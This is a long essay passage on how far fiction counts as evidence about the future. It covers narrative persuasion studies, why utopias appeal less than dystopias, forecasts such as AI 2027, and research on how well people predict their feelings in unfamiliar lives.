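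Green and Brock presented "Murder at the Mall" to some readers as a short story from a literary magazine and to others as a newspaper report. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed readers were or what they came to believe. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, found no difference in the reading behaviour of 1,742 people between stories introduced as true and stories introduced as fictional. So reminding people that a story is only a story may not help much. Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, cite earlier experiments by Appel suggesting that the persuasive effects of stories last.

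*It's the End of the World and They Know It*, by the political scientists Jones and Paris (2018), reports three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 people of college age. Some read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel elite rules a downtrodden population, and watched scenes from the film. Others saw nothing. All of them then rated, on a 100-point scale, how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust. Across the three experiments, average support for armed rebellion was 27 in the *Hunger Games* group and 20 in the other group. For violent protest, the figures were 27 and 21. Support for civil disobedience and trust in politicians did not change.

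Jones and Paris replicated the result with a second dystopian series, *Divergent*. They explain in Good Authority that they also showed one group violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* films and another group real news about anti-government protests in Thailand, and neither had much effect. The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because they used a lenient statistical test that looks for change in only one direction. Even on that test, the third experiment found no significant difference in support for armed rebellion or violent protest between those who saw *The Hunger Games* and those who saw nothing. Jones and Paris also asked participants what would be justified rather than what was likely to happen.

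Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a case much closer to Yudkowsky's. Their survey experiment, which they describe in another article for Good Authority, examined whether science fiction affects opinions about banning autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Science fiction had no effect on the general population's opinions, but it appeared to influence people who consume a lot of it. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not change support for the campaign either. She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, rather than the name.

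Fiction can therefore change what people believe about small facts and how common they think violence is, but their measured attitudes shift only modestly, and sometimes not at all. Yudkowsky's claim that viewers use films as historical precedents is plausible, but these researchers didn't test it directly. In their experiments, they never asked people to forecast the distant future after watching a film about it.

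### When a story can help a forecaster

Yudkowsky himself allows that an author's forecast can be evidence. He recalls a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who has the most advanced technology of anyone in the story but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a man who did not exist. But Vinge did choose to write the character this way, and Yudkowsky accepts that this choice deserves some weight.

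The weight this evidence deserves depends on why Vinge weakened the character. If he was trying to show what he thought most likely, the likelihood ratio is above 1, and it rises with how much he knew about the subject. If he did it because an all-powerful character would have ruined the plot, he would have written the same thing whatever he believed, and the ratio is 1. Readers usually can't tell which reason he had, so an essay in which the same author forecasts directly is better evidence than the novel.

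Stories can also suggest possibilities that a forecaster would otherwise miss. In *scenario planning*, people write several contrasting accounts of the future and ask how a plan would turn out in each. This can be useful even if none of the scenarios is likely. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned against relying mainly on them to estimate probabilities. The story about Poland may have both drawn the Istanbul forecasters' attention to a real danger and made them overestimate it. Using several scenarios helps address Yudkowsky's complaint that a famous film leads everyone to discuss the same future, but planners still have to estimate separately how likely each scenario is.

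If a narrative includes dates and measurable claims, people can later check them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group called the AI Futures Project, tells the story of AI development from 2025 to 2027, ending with systems far more capable than people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is unlikely. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first part of the story with events and estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, so a year of predicted progress would take about eighteen months. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of programming ability would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. It also predicted that its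 fictional leading company, OpenBrain, would be earning at a rate of $18 billion a year, which the group compared with OpenAI's actual rate of about $20 billion. The group judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. However, it was grading its own work, and another way of averaging the same predictions gave 75% or 84% instead of 65%. Some claims are also hard to grade. A commenter on the forum version of the grading pointed out that nobody can check whether a fictional company's system was "aligned", meaning that it had the goals its makers intended, until something goes wrong.

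One narrative's success is weak evidence for narrative forecasting in general, because people are more likely to remember the narratives that did well. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, had written a similar forecast in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says with some exaggeration that he "got it all right". The same article lists several misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in the middle of 2024, but they came in late 2022.

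Yudkowsky also writes fables to illustrate his arguments, and a reader recently accused one of them of relying on fictional evidence. In the fable, two alien robots called Klurl and Trapaucius argue about what they will find on a planet, which turns out to be Earth and closely matches the examples Klurl has been giving. The reader complained that this makes Klurl's reasoning look far more precise than it is. Another reader replied that the coincidence was not supposed to support the argument, since Klurl denies several times that he can predict so narrowly. This defender thought that a story is fair if its outcome is typical of real life, so a character can fairly take a woodworking class and then build a table, but not pray and then win the lottery. That is a reasonable test, but readers can apply it only if they already know, from outside the story, how often people who take woodworking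 classes manage to build a table.

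## Why are appealing utopias harder to write than dystopias?

Nick Bostrom said in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024) that most people could name several dystopias but would have trouble naming a single utopia. He added that readers wouldn't want to live in most attempted utopias. Yudkowsky, in *Serious Stories*, says that people wouldn't want to live in any utopia ever constructed, whether in philosophy, fiction or religion.

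Some utopias do appeal to readers. Bellamy's admirers founded clubs to promote his ideas, and *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a psychology paper, argues that utopian visions exist across cultures and can motivate people to change their societies. But many readers dislike a utopia even though they share many of its author's aims, as Morris disliked Bellamy's. Their dislike could be important evidence that good worlds would be unpleasant to live in, or it could show only that good worlds are hard to describe.

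### Happiness by contrast

George Orwell, writing as John Freeman in the socialist weekly *Tribune* on 20 December 1943, argued that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except as relief from effort or pain. His example is the Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who seem to him happy in a way that the inhabitants of utopias do not. They are in high spirits because for once they have enough to eat, and Christmas comes only once a year. A writer who makes that relief permanent in a utopia removes the contrast that made it attractive.

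Orwell lists many utopias that fail to appeal. H. G. Wells's utopias have no war, poverty, disease or overwork. Orwell grants that everybody hopes for a world without these things, but he doubts that anyone wants to live in the one Wells describes. Morris's utopia, *News from Nowhere*, left Orwell with an impression of "watery melancholy". Jonathan Swift attacked human society brilliantly in the early parts of *Gulliver's Travels*, but the wise horses he admired, the Houyhnhnms, are dreary creatures who avoid fuss and seem rather glad to die. Preachers can terrify a congregation with the details of hell, but they fall back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven.

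Orwell compares the creators of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He could mean that life without toothache is dull to read about, even though it is much better than life with it. Or he could mean that relief wears off, so people in a permanent utopia would stop enjoying it. Orwell seems to believe both, since he says that utopian writers tried to prolong something that was valuable only because it was temporary.

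Only the claim that happiness needs suffering would count against good worlds. It is about how feelings change over time, which psychologists study as hedonic adaptation, and a reader's boredom with a book isn't evidence for it. Yudkowsky doubts the claim. If the mildest pleasures came to feel as pain does when pain was absent, people born unable to feel pain might find a shortage of pleasure intolerable, and he has never heard of any who do. This is weak evidence, because such people can still feel grief and loneliness.

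Contrast also helps explain why utopias go out of date. Orwell notes that overworked, poor people pictured heaven as endless rest in a city paved with gold. Bostrom makes a similar point about the Land of Cockaigne, a medieval fantasy of continual feasting, which no longer impresses people with full fridges. Bellamy's guaranteed jobs may have attracted readers in the 1880s partly because so many feared unemployment. If so, a utopia's appeal depends on what its readers lack. But this doesn't mean that having enough to eat is worth less than it was in the Middle Ages, only that it is harder to get excited about.

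Orwell still wanted a better world even though he couldn't picture one. He wrote while soldiers were bleeding to death in the Russian snow, and he thought making such things impossible was a good objective, even if nobody could say in detail what a peaceful world would be like. He also suggested that socialism's real aim was human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

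In his 2021 essay *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says he thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction from challenges, and much of their friendship from shared difficulties and jokes at somebody's expense. They sound homogeneous because a specific description has to show particular ways of living, and readers who imagine everybody living that way see a society without choice. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, and a fictional world is never rich enough to include them all.

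Dullness might be a real defect if the society described has no challenges. Homogeneity more likely comes from the limits of a book. A novel that follows twelve residents of a city of ten million has to leave out almost every way of living there, even if the city is London. Alienness depends on the reader. Karnofsky thinks today's world could easily sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived a thousand years ago, and Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the example of Benjamin Franklin.

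Some recent utopian novels, such as Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, use many voices, along with invented interviews, policy reports, obituaries and meeting transcripts. *The Low Bar* (2024), an essay in the *SFRA Review*, credits them with making the novels more realistic. These devices also let an author show people who live differently or disagree.

Karnofsky's main example of an unappealing utopia is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned rural community. Its members work about four hours a day, change workplaces whenever they like, and spend their free time on things like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky thinks each sentence of this description sounds like an improvement for most people. But when he pictures the whole, he sees fake smiles, half-hearted games of tennis and "a vague, ominous pressure not to complain". Details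 such as communal child-rearing and a taboo on thanking people make it worse, and he ends up imagining a community whose members are brainwashed or too scared to object.

The description mentions no fear, so Karnofsky must have added it. This may be reasonable, because when nobody in a real community complains, the reason is often that complaining is dangerous. But in that case he doubts a prediction, that Skinner's arrangements would work as described, and he hasn't judged a community whose members really are content and unafraid. He was also reacting to Wikipedia's summary of the novel, which has little room for anything Skinner did to make his characters believable.

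Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people, through the online service Positly, about the most appealing utopias he could find and some he had written himself. According to *What if AI development goes well*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poll was meant to find out which utopias people would most like to live in. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. In the highest-rated one, people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want, and they all feel happy and fulfilled and have strong friendships. A utopia built around government scored very badly, although the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left.

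Single features were much more popular than whole utopias. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher. Orwell had noticed the same thing about Wells's readers, who welcomed the end of each evil but didn't want to live in the resulting world.

The survey has some limits as evidence. The winning description promised happiness, wealth and friendship as well as freedom, so its score doesn't show how much the freedom mattered. An average can also hide strong disagreement. If half the respondents thought a utopia could hardly be better and gave it 5, while the other half gave it 2, it would average 3.5. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends a story, "Chaser 6", that he thinks some readers will find a utopia and others a dystopia. His essays also give no score for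 a description of ordinary life today, which might have scored no higher than the utopias.

Bostrom compares utopias to plastic surgery to explain why people might like the parts more than the whole. Removing a large wart probably improves a face, but someone who keeps making supposed improvements eventually spoils it. He thinks the present world would clearly be better without childhood leukaemia, but that after enough such changes it would stop being attractive. If he is right, the whole might really be worse than its parts, because the changes interact.

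Longer descriptions may also give readers more to object to. Suppose a utopia has ten features and 7% of readers dislike each one, independently of the others. Only about 48% of readers will like all ten, so more than half will dislike something about the world, even though 93% like any given feature. The world might still be very good for those readers if they could live there without taking part in the features they dislike.

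### One bad detail

One disliked feature can easily outweigh nine that a reader likes. The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman called this *negativity dominance* in a 2001 paper. Most people won't eat a delicious meal that a cockroach has briefly touched, but touching a plate of cockroaches with delicious food doesn't make anyone want to eat them. Rozin and Royzman proposed that people judge mixtures of good and bad to be worse than the separate parts would suggest, and that people have more varied and detailed ideas of bad things than of good ones.

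In the same year, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reviewed research on subjects such as emotions, close relationships, learning and first impressions in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*. They concluded that bad events generally affect people more strongly than comparable good ones. People also form bad impressions of others more quickly than good ones, and are slower to give them up.

This helps explain the advantage of dystopias, which need only a few terrible features to frighten readers. A utopia's author has to avoid including even one feature that readers find repellent. *Walden Two*'s taboo on saying thank you is a small custom, but it seems to have greatly lowered Karnofsky's opinion of the place. Yudkowsky adds that human bodies are better at pain than at pleasure. A novice can cause extreme pain in seconds with a kick, but nobody can produce an equally intense pleasure so easily. He suggests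 that great stories may be tragic because a story has to exaggerate to affect its readers, and happiness "can't shout loud enough".

In 2019, the political scientists Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir published a study that measured the bodily reactions of more than a thousand people in seventeen countries as they watched news reports. On average, people reacted more strongly to bad news, but individuals differed a great deal, and many did not show this difference. So a preference for grim stories may be less universal than it seems from what publishers and film studios produce.

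Other psychologists doubt that the difference is all in people's minds. Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2017 that good things really are more alike than bad ones. For example, a room is pleasant only within a narrow range of temperatures, but it can be unpleasant by being too hot or too cold. If this is also true of societies, writers have more ways to make a dystopia distinctive, and utopias will tend to resemble one another however skilful their writers are. That resemblance wouldn't make a good society worse to live in, just as people in a comfortable room have no reason to mind that other comfortable rooms are at the same temperature.

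Negativity bias therefore gives no reason to think that good worlds are unpleasant. It also doesn't fully explain how readers react, because a general preference for bad news would make utopias less gripping than dystopias but wouldn't necessarily make them seem sinister.

### Good stories and good lives

Another difficulty may be that good stories need things to go badly for their characters. Yudkowsky says that he couldn't write fiction as a child because he made things go well for his characters, as he wanted them to in real life. He later learned from the novelist Orson Scott Card that stories are about people's pain, and from a writing manual by Jack Bickham that every scene must end in disaster. He concludes that "the best story and the best life will be produced by different criteria". Readers admire the *Iliad*, for example, but few of them would choose to live in a besieged city,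 and people who live without that kind of danger don't usually feel that their lives are empty.

A world that would be good to live in can therefore be tedious to read about, while a terrible one can be fascinating. If a novelist covers thirty years of a character's happy marriage in one chapter, the character lives through all those years, but the reader spends perhaps twenty minutes on a summary in which nothing goes wrong.

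*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) imagines that people have safely developed machines far more intelligent than themselves and used the resulting wealth and technology well. Human labour is obsolete. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom acknowledges that such a world is difficult to write about because it would break every convention of storytelling. He sets the book around a week of lectures by a fictional version of himself, and the reviewer finds that he often evokes the feeling of a utopia without suspense instead of describing its details.

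But Bostrom attributes only some of the unease about such a world to storytelling. He told Clearer Thinking that practical needs, such as earning a living and looking after one's teeth, give human lives their shape, much as an exoskeleton holds an insect together. If machines could do everything better, people might lose the sense that anyone needed them. This would be a real loss, and a reader who finds the world dull may have noticed it. Bostrom's partial answer is that people could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball into eighteen holes using only a club. He is optimistic overall about life in such a world, but thinks it might require people to reconsider some of their values.

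What makes a life interesting to live may also differ from what makes it interesting to watch. A golfer can be absorbed in a round that would bore spectators. In a 2024 review of *Deep Utopia*, the Bayesian Investor blogger says Bostrom spends many pages on whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. The blogger was unsure what kind of interestingness Bostrom valued.

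Yudkowsky wonders whether a lack of stories to set in a utopia might be a warning that something is wrong with it. When he was younger, he imagined a safe artificial intelligence as a genie that would grant individual wishes. He could think of no stories to set in that world, since anyone with a problem would wish it away, and he put this down to the difficulty of writing about utopias. He later decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea, and thought that his failure to think of a story he would want to read might have been a clue to why he wouldn't want to live there.

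How good this test is depends on what a story needs. If every story needs a disaster, most good worlds will have few stories, and failing to think of one is very little evidence against a world. If a story only needs someone who wants something and has to work for it, a good world should have plenty of stories, and failing to find one would be a bad sign. Yudkowsky himself suggests that stories might need striving rather than pain, and says this might be testable.

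### Plots without disasters

The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin argued in her 1986 essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction" that stories are not essentially about conflict. She took up a suggestion that one of the earliest human inventions was a container for gathered food. She thought the hunter became the hero, and the spear the model for a plot, because people who hunted mammoths had more exciting tales to tell than people who gathered wild oats. Le Guin preferred to think of a novel as a bag that holds things in relation to one another. She accepted that conflict may be one of those things, but denied that it describes the whole novel.

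*Kishōtenketsu*, a four-part form common in Japanese storytelling and derived from Chinese poetry, also organises a story without requiring a conflict. Its parts are an introduction, a development, a turn, and a conclusion that connects the turn with what came before. For example, a woman picks plums in her orchard, and her neighbours help her make jam. The scene changes to a boy who is homesick on his first morning in a distant city. He opens a cupboard and finds a jar labelled in his grandmother's handwriting. Nobody opposes anybody, and the interest comes from seeing how the two halves fit together. Many stories with this structure do contain conflicts, so the form shows only that a plot can work without one.

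Becky Chambers's popular book *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), which won a Hugo Award, is set in a very pleasant world. People gave up factories long ago and left half their land to the wilderness. Dex, a monk, travels between villages, serving tea and listening to people's troubles. Dex is good at this and has everything a person could ask for, but is still dissatisfied. Dex goes into the wilderness and meets a friendly robot who wants to know what humans need. The story has no villain and no threat to society.

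Writers can also set stories in a world that keeps improving but is never perfect, which the writer Kevin Kelly has called a "protopia". Such a world still has diseases to cure and places to explore, and each solution may create new problems. Its characters can fail at things they care about even while the world as a whole improves.

These examples count against the view that a story needs disasters, but not the view that it needs some kind of lack, since Dex is restless and the boy is homesick. Orwell could say that Chambers's world, like the Cratchits' Christmas, is convincing because its happiness is incomplete. The *Star Trek* series and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels are even weaker counterexamples. Karnofsky considers them the most successful utopian visions today, but points out that most of their action takes place where an advanced civilisation meets a hostile one.

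If incompleteness is enough for a story, Yudkowsky's test is of some use. Somebody who can't think of a story set in an imagined world should ask what its inhabitants might want and fail to get. In the genie's world, the answer may be almost nothing, which is a reason for concern. But stories may also be hard to think of because the author has described the world in two sentences and hasn't thought about its inhabitants. The test can't show that a world is good, since wars provide more stories than almost anything else.

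### What a failed utopia is worth as evidence

If readers find nearly all fictional utopias dull or frightening, whether the worlds they describe are good or bad, then a utopia's failure to appeal is hardly any evidence against its world. Orwell's list of failed utopias is long, but it would be very similar even if many of those worlds were good, because every author had to do without contrast, choose a few lives to describe, and hold the attention of readers who expect trouble.

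A more specific complaint can be much stronger evidence that a utopia is flawed. A reader who objects to the slavery in More's *Utopia* has found something that would affect the inhabitants every day. By contrast, a reader may be bored by a description of a contented afternoon of tennis, but the players would not share that boredom.

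## How well do people predict what an unfamiliar life would feel like?

Readers often judge an imagined society by predicting how they would feel living in it. Psychologists call this kind of prediction *affective forecasting* and have tested it by comparing people's predictions with the feelings that they or others later report. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, people nearly always know whether a change will feel good or bad, but they are much worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

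People mispredict what an unfamiliar life would feel like mostly because they think too much about the feature that would change and overlook how well they would adjust to it. Suppose a novel describes a city under the Antarctic ice whose residents never see the sky. A reader thinks about the missing sky rather than the work, friends and meals that residents mostly think about. The reader also imagines arriving in the city, but the residents have had years to adjust to it.

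### Thinking too much about what differs

Schkade and Kahneman (1998) originally wanted to know how well people could predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, they tested this indirectly with 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from -5 to +5. Others predicted how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

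The students rated their own lives 2.8 on average, and the two regions differed by only 0.01 after the researchers adjusted for differences such as ethnicity. But students in both regions expected Californians to be happier. Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57, and Californians predicted 0.64.

The students were right that Californians enjoyed their weather more. Satisfaction with winter weather differed by about four points. But they were wrong to think this would make much difference to overall life satisfaction. Schkade and Kahneman call this a *focusing illusion*, giving too much weight to whatever part of a thing one is attending to. Students also rated climate as more important to the well-being of someone in the other region than to that of someone in their own. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe nearly the same error as *focalism*. Football fans imagining how they will feel after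 a big win think only about the game and forget that they will also have deadlines at work and a car to fix.

Schkade and Kahneman compared different groups of students and did not follow anyone who moved. Students who hate the cold may have avoided Michigan, in which case the study understates how much the weather would matter to them.

The illusion is also less serious when people focus on something that really is important. A reader of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* thinks a lot about the telescreens that watch people in their homes, but so do the characters, because the wrong facial expression can get them arrested. Residents of the Antarctic city have no such reason to think about the sky all day. To correct for the illusion, a reader can ask how often someone who lived with a feature would think about it.

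Comparing two imagined societies can produce a related error. The Happier Lives Institute describes a 2003 experiment with students who were about to move into randomly assigned dormitories. The students expected the buildings, which differed a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social life, which differed little. Yet when researchers asked them directly, the students said social life mattered more. Someone comparing two utopias might similarly focus on technology and architecture and overlook whether people in both have friends.

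### Overlooking how people adjust

People also have ways of making bad events hurt less, such as deciding that a former partner was never right for them. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, call this the "psychological immune system". It works mostly without people noticing, so they leave it out of their predictions.

Their first study compared students who had never had a romantic break-up with students who had, and single students with students in relationships. The second was about tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse to junior professors after some years. Junior professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be after either decision, and former junior professors reported how happy they were. In the third, voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's election predicted how happy they would be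 a month after their candidate won or lost, and the researchers telephoned 25 of them a month later. All ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-up, up to two months earlier | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Refusal of tenure, first five years | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Own candidate lost, a month later | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| New relationship, up to six months old | 5.8 | 5.9 |
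| Award of tenure, first five years | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Own candidate won, a month later | 4.9 | 4.4 |

People underestimated how happy they would be after each of the three bad events by more than a point. Their predictions about good events were closer, and only the one about tenure was clearly too high. We would expect this if the psychological immune system repairs bad feelings but doesn't improve good ones. Gilbert and colleagues accept other possible explanations, such as that losing a job or a partner is a bigger event than gaining one.

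Some of these figures come from very few people. Only 20 professors without tenure replied, and the university had turned down seven of them in the previous five years. For the sixth to tenth years after the decision, the predictions were about right. The professors who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, so that those who were refused were the ones who minded least. The election study avoids this problem because the same voters predicted their feelings and later reported them. Voters on the losing side also came to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, than they had expected to, although he had not yet taken office.

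Morris may be making a similar mistake when he worries about retirement at forty-five, since he pictures a man suddenly changing all his habits, which describes only the first few weeks. Bellamy's Bostonians have expected since childhood to retire at that age, and most retired people in his city have been retired for years.

Healthy people seem to make the same mistake about illness. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 patients with kidney failure who went to a clinic three times a week to have a machine filter their blood. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, both groups carried handheld computers that beeped at random moments and prompted them to rate their mood from -2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

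The dialysis patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when the healthy people imagined being patients, they predicted an average of -0.38. They expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant overall, when patients actually found it pleasant. Riis and colleagues note that people rarely mispredict whether a feeling will be good or bad.

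The patients also exaggerated the difference. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the mood of people who were healthy. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients were imagining the joy of *becoming* healthy, the kind of relief that Orwell thought utopian writers mistakenly tried to make permanent. If so, people can misjudge even a life they used to live.

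Patients in this study might have called a feeling "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it only slightly pleasant. Riis and colleagues could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because they had found a similar gap with more precisely defined scales. The participants may also have been unrepresentative, since only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part. However, those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was 0.74.

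### How far people adapt

*Hedonic adaptation* is the partial or full return of felt happiness to its earlier level after a change in circumstances. The best-known evidence comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which reports interviews with 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 non-winners, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the non-winners, and they took less pleasure in everyday events.

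The paralysed accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the lottery winners, though people often cite it as showing that the two groups were equally happy. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners averaged 4.0, the comparison group 3.8 and the victims 3.0, which is above the middle of the scale but well below the other two groups. The study is also weak evidence about whether winning makes people happier, because a comparison of two groups of 22 would detect an increase of a third of a standard deviation only about one time in five.

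Larger studies suggest that adaptation is often incomplete. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas used surveys that had questioned the same people year after year to compare the life satisfaction of 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations and recovered very little over the following years. Riis and colleagues couldn't have seen such a fall in any individual, because they had no measurements from before their patients fell ill. But people may well also adapt better to kidney failure than to the conditions Lucas studied.

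In 2020, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a much larger study of lottery winners. They surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a big draw and compared the winners of large prizes with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Money seems to improve how people judge their lives more than how they feel from day to day.

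Replication Index (2026) objects that a theory of complete adaptation can't explain why some couples live together happily for fifty years or more. The Happier Lives Institute suggests that people adapt less well to depression and chronic pain than to many physical disabilities, because low mood and pain often demand attention and a disability does not always do so.

People may adapt more easily to a change that is permanent. The same review describes research on patients after an ostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients whose operation was permanent were more satisfied with their lives than those who could hope to have it reversed. If this is true more generally, people born in the Antarctic city who expect to die there might miss the sky less than a visitor would. But if the darkness kept them awake every night, they would probably keep suffering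 from it.

### A dispute about the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that researchers have exaggerated how badly people predict their feelings. In a typical study, researchers ask people how happy they will be "in general" after some event, and later ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the event. People may take the first question to be about their feelings towards the event itself. In studies of an election and an exam, Levine and colleagues found that people predicted those feelings accurately but overestimated how the event would affect their feelings in general. Clearer wording reduced this error.

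In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that Levine and colleagues had left many contrary studies out of their review of earlier research, miscoded some of those they included, and combined experimental conditions that were supposed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same even with the exclusions and recoding their critics wanted.

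Gilbert and colleagues had considered a similar objection in 1998. They argued that when people fail to realise how little they will think about an event later, they are making a real error, and the result is not an accident of wording. They also ran laboratory experiments in which people predicted how they would feel just minutes after getting bad news, too soon to have forgotten it. In one, students learned that they had the worst of three personality types, according to either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. Across these experiments, people expected to feel bad for longer than they did, and their predictions did not depend on how easy the bad news would be to explain away.

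Who is right doesn't matter very much for judging imagined societies. Even if Levine and colleagues are right, and readers can predict exactly how they would feel whenever they thought of the missing sky, readers still have to work out how often they would think of it. The residents' happiness depends on both.

*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) calls it "too simple" to say that people generally mispredict the intensity of their emotions, since some studies find overestimates, some underestimates and some accurate predictions. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026), Moeck, Grewal and colleagues asked 209 adults in Australia each evening how they would feel the next day, then asked up to nine times during that day how they felt. On a 100-point scale, participants overestimated their positive feelings by only about 3 points. They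 were less accurate about a whole week. On average, they predicted negative feelings of about 40, reported 24 during the week, and recalled 32 at the end of it.

Moeck and colleagues also distinguish between predicting the level of a feeling and predicting the order. When people forecast a better day than usual, they tended to have one, but the improvement was only about a quarter as large as they had predicted. An earlier meta-analysis they cite also found that forecasts tend to be wrong about levels but right about order. This is encouraging, but it concerns people predicting another day of a life they already know.

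### Asking someone who has lived it

People may predict how an experience will feel more accurately by asking someone who has had it than by imagining it. In a 2009 experiment, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. The women predicted more accurately when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him than when they saw his photograph and profile. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, had a similar result. Yet participants believed that information about the event would be more useful than someone else's reaction to it.

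Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed that they were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% for bad moods and 53% for good moods. Cheerful people may have more friends, which could explain part of this difference, but the difference is consistent with what Riis and colleagues found among dialysis patients.

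Nobody can report on life in 2300, and the contented Bostonians of *Looking Backward* show only how Edward Bellamy imagined people would feel. But readers can sometimes find real people who live with one feature of an imagined world. If a story is set in a city without sunlight, for example, crews who spend the winter at Antarctic research stations can describe what months of darkness are like. However, these crews volunteered and know they will go home. Their reports also can't show how the darkness would combine with the city's other features.

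The women on the speed dates were students at the same university, so one woman's reaction was a good guide to another's. People in 2300 may want very different things than we do. Even if we could read their reports, these would be good evidence of how they felt about their own lives, but not necessarily of how we would feel living there.

### When the experience changes the person

L. A. Paul thinks that for some experiences, imagination fails for a deeper reason than misplaced attention. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks readers to imagine they have one chance to become a vampire. All their friends have already done it, and say that it is wonderful, that they would never go back, and that no human can understand what it is like.

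Paul's argument about becoming a vampire begins with the usual account of rational choice, in which people compare how valuable the possible outcomes would be for them. The value of being a vampire depends largely on what it is like to be one, which nobody can know without becoming one. Becoming a vampire would also change what the person cares about. Someone who now hates the idea of drinking blood would come to love it, so it isn't clear whether they should decide by their present preferences or their later ones. Paul thinks real choices, such as whether to have a child, have the same structure.

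The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, among others, has objected that being unable to imagine an outcome only makes its value uncertain, and that people often make rational decisions under uncertainty. Someone who can't imagine parenthood can find out how satisfied parents are, especially parents who resemble them, and estimate their own chances of being satisfied. L. A. Paul replies that a person who chooses this way lets statistics about other people replace their own view of how they want to live.

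Paul's reply is more convincing for a personal decision than for a judgement about a distant future. A person choosing whether to become a parent may reasonably want the choice to express who they are. But if the question is whether life in 2300 would be good for the people living then, the answer need not express anything about the reader. Pettigrew's method would suit that question, but it needs statistics, and there are none for life in 2300. Paul's point about changed preferences also still applies. If the residents of a future society love things we find repugnant, their satisfaction doesn't by itself settle whether their society is good.

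### How these errors affect good and bad futures

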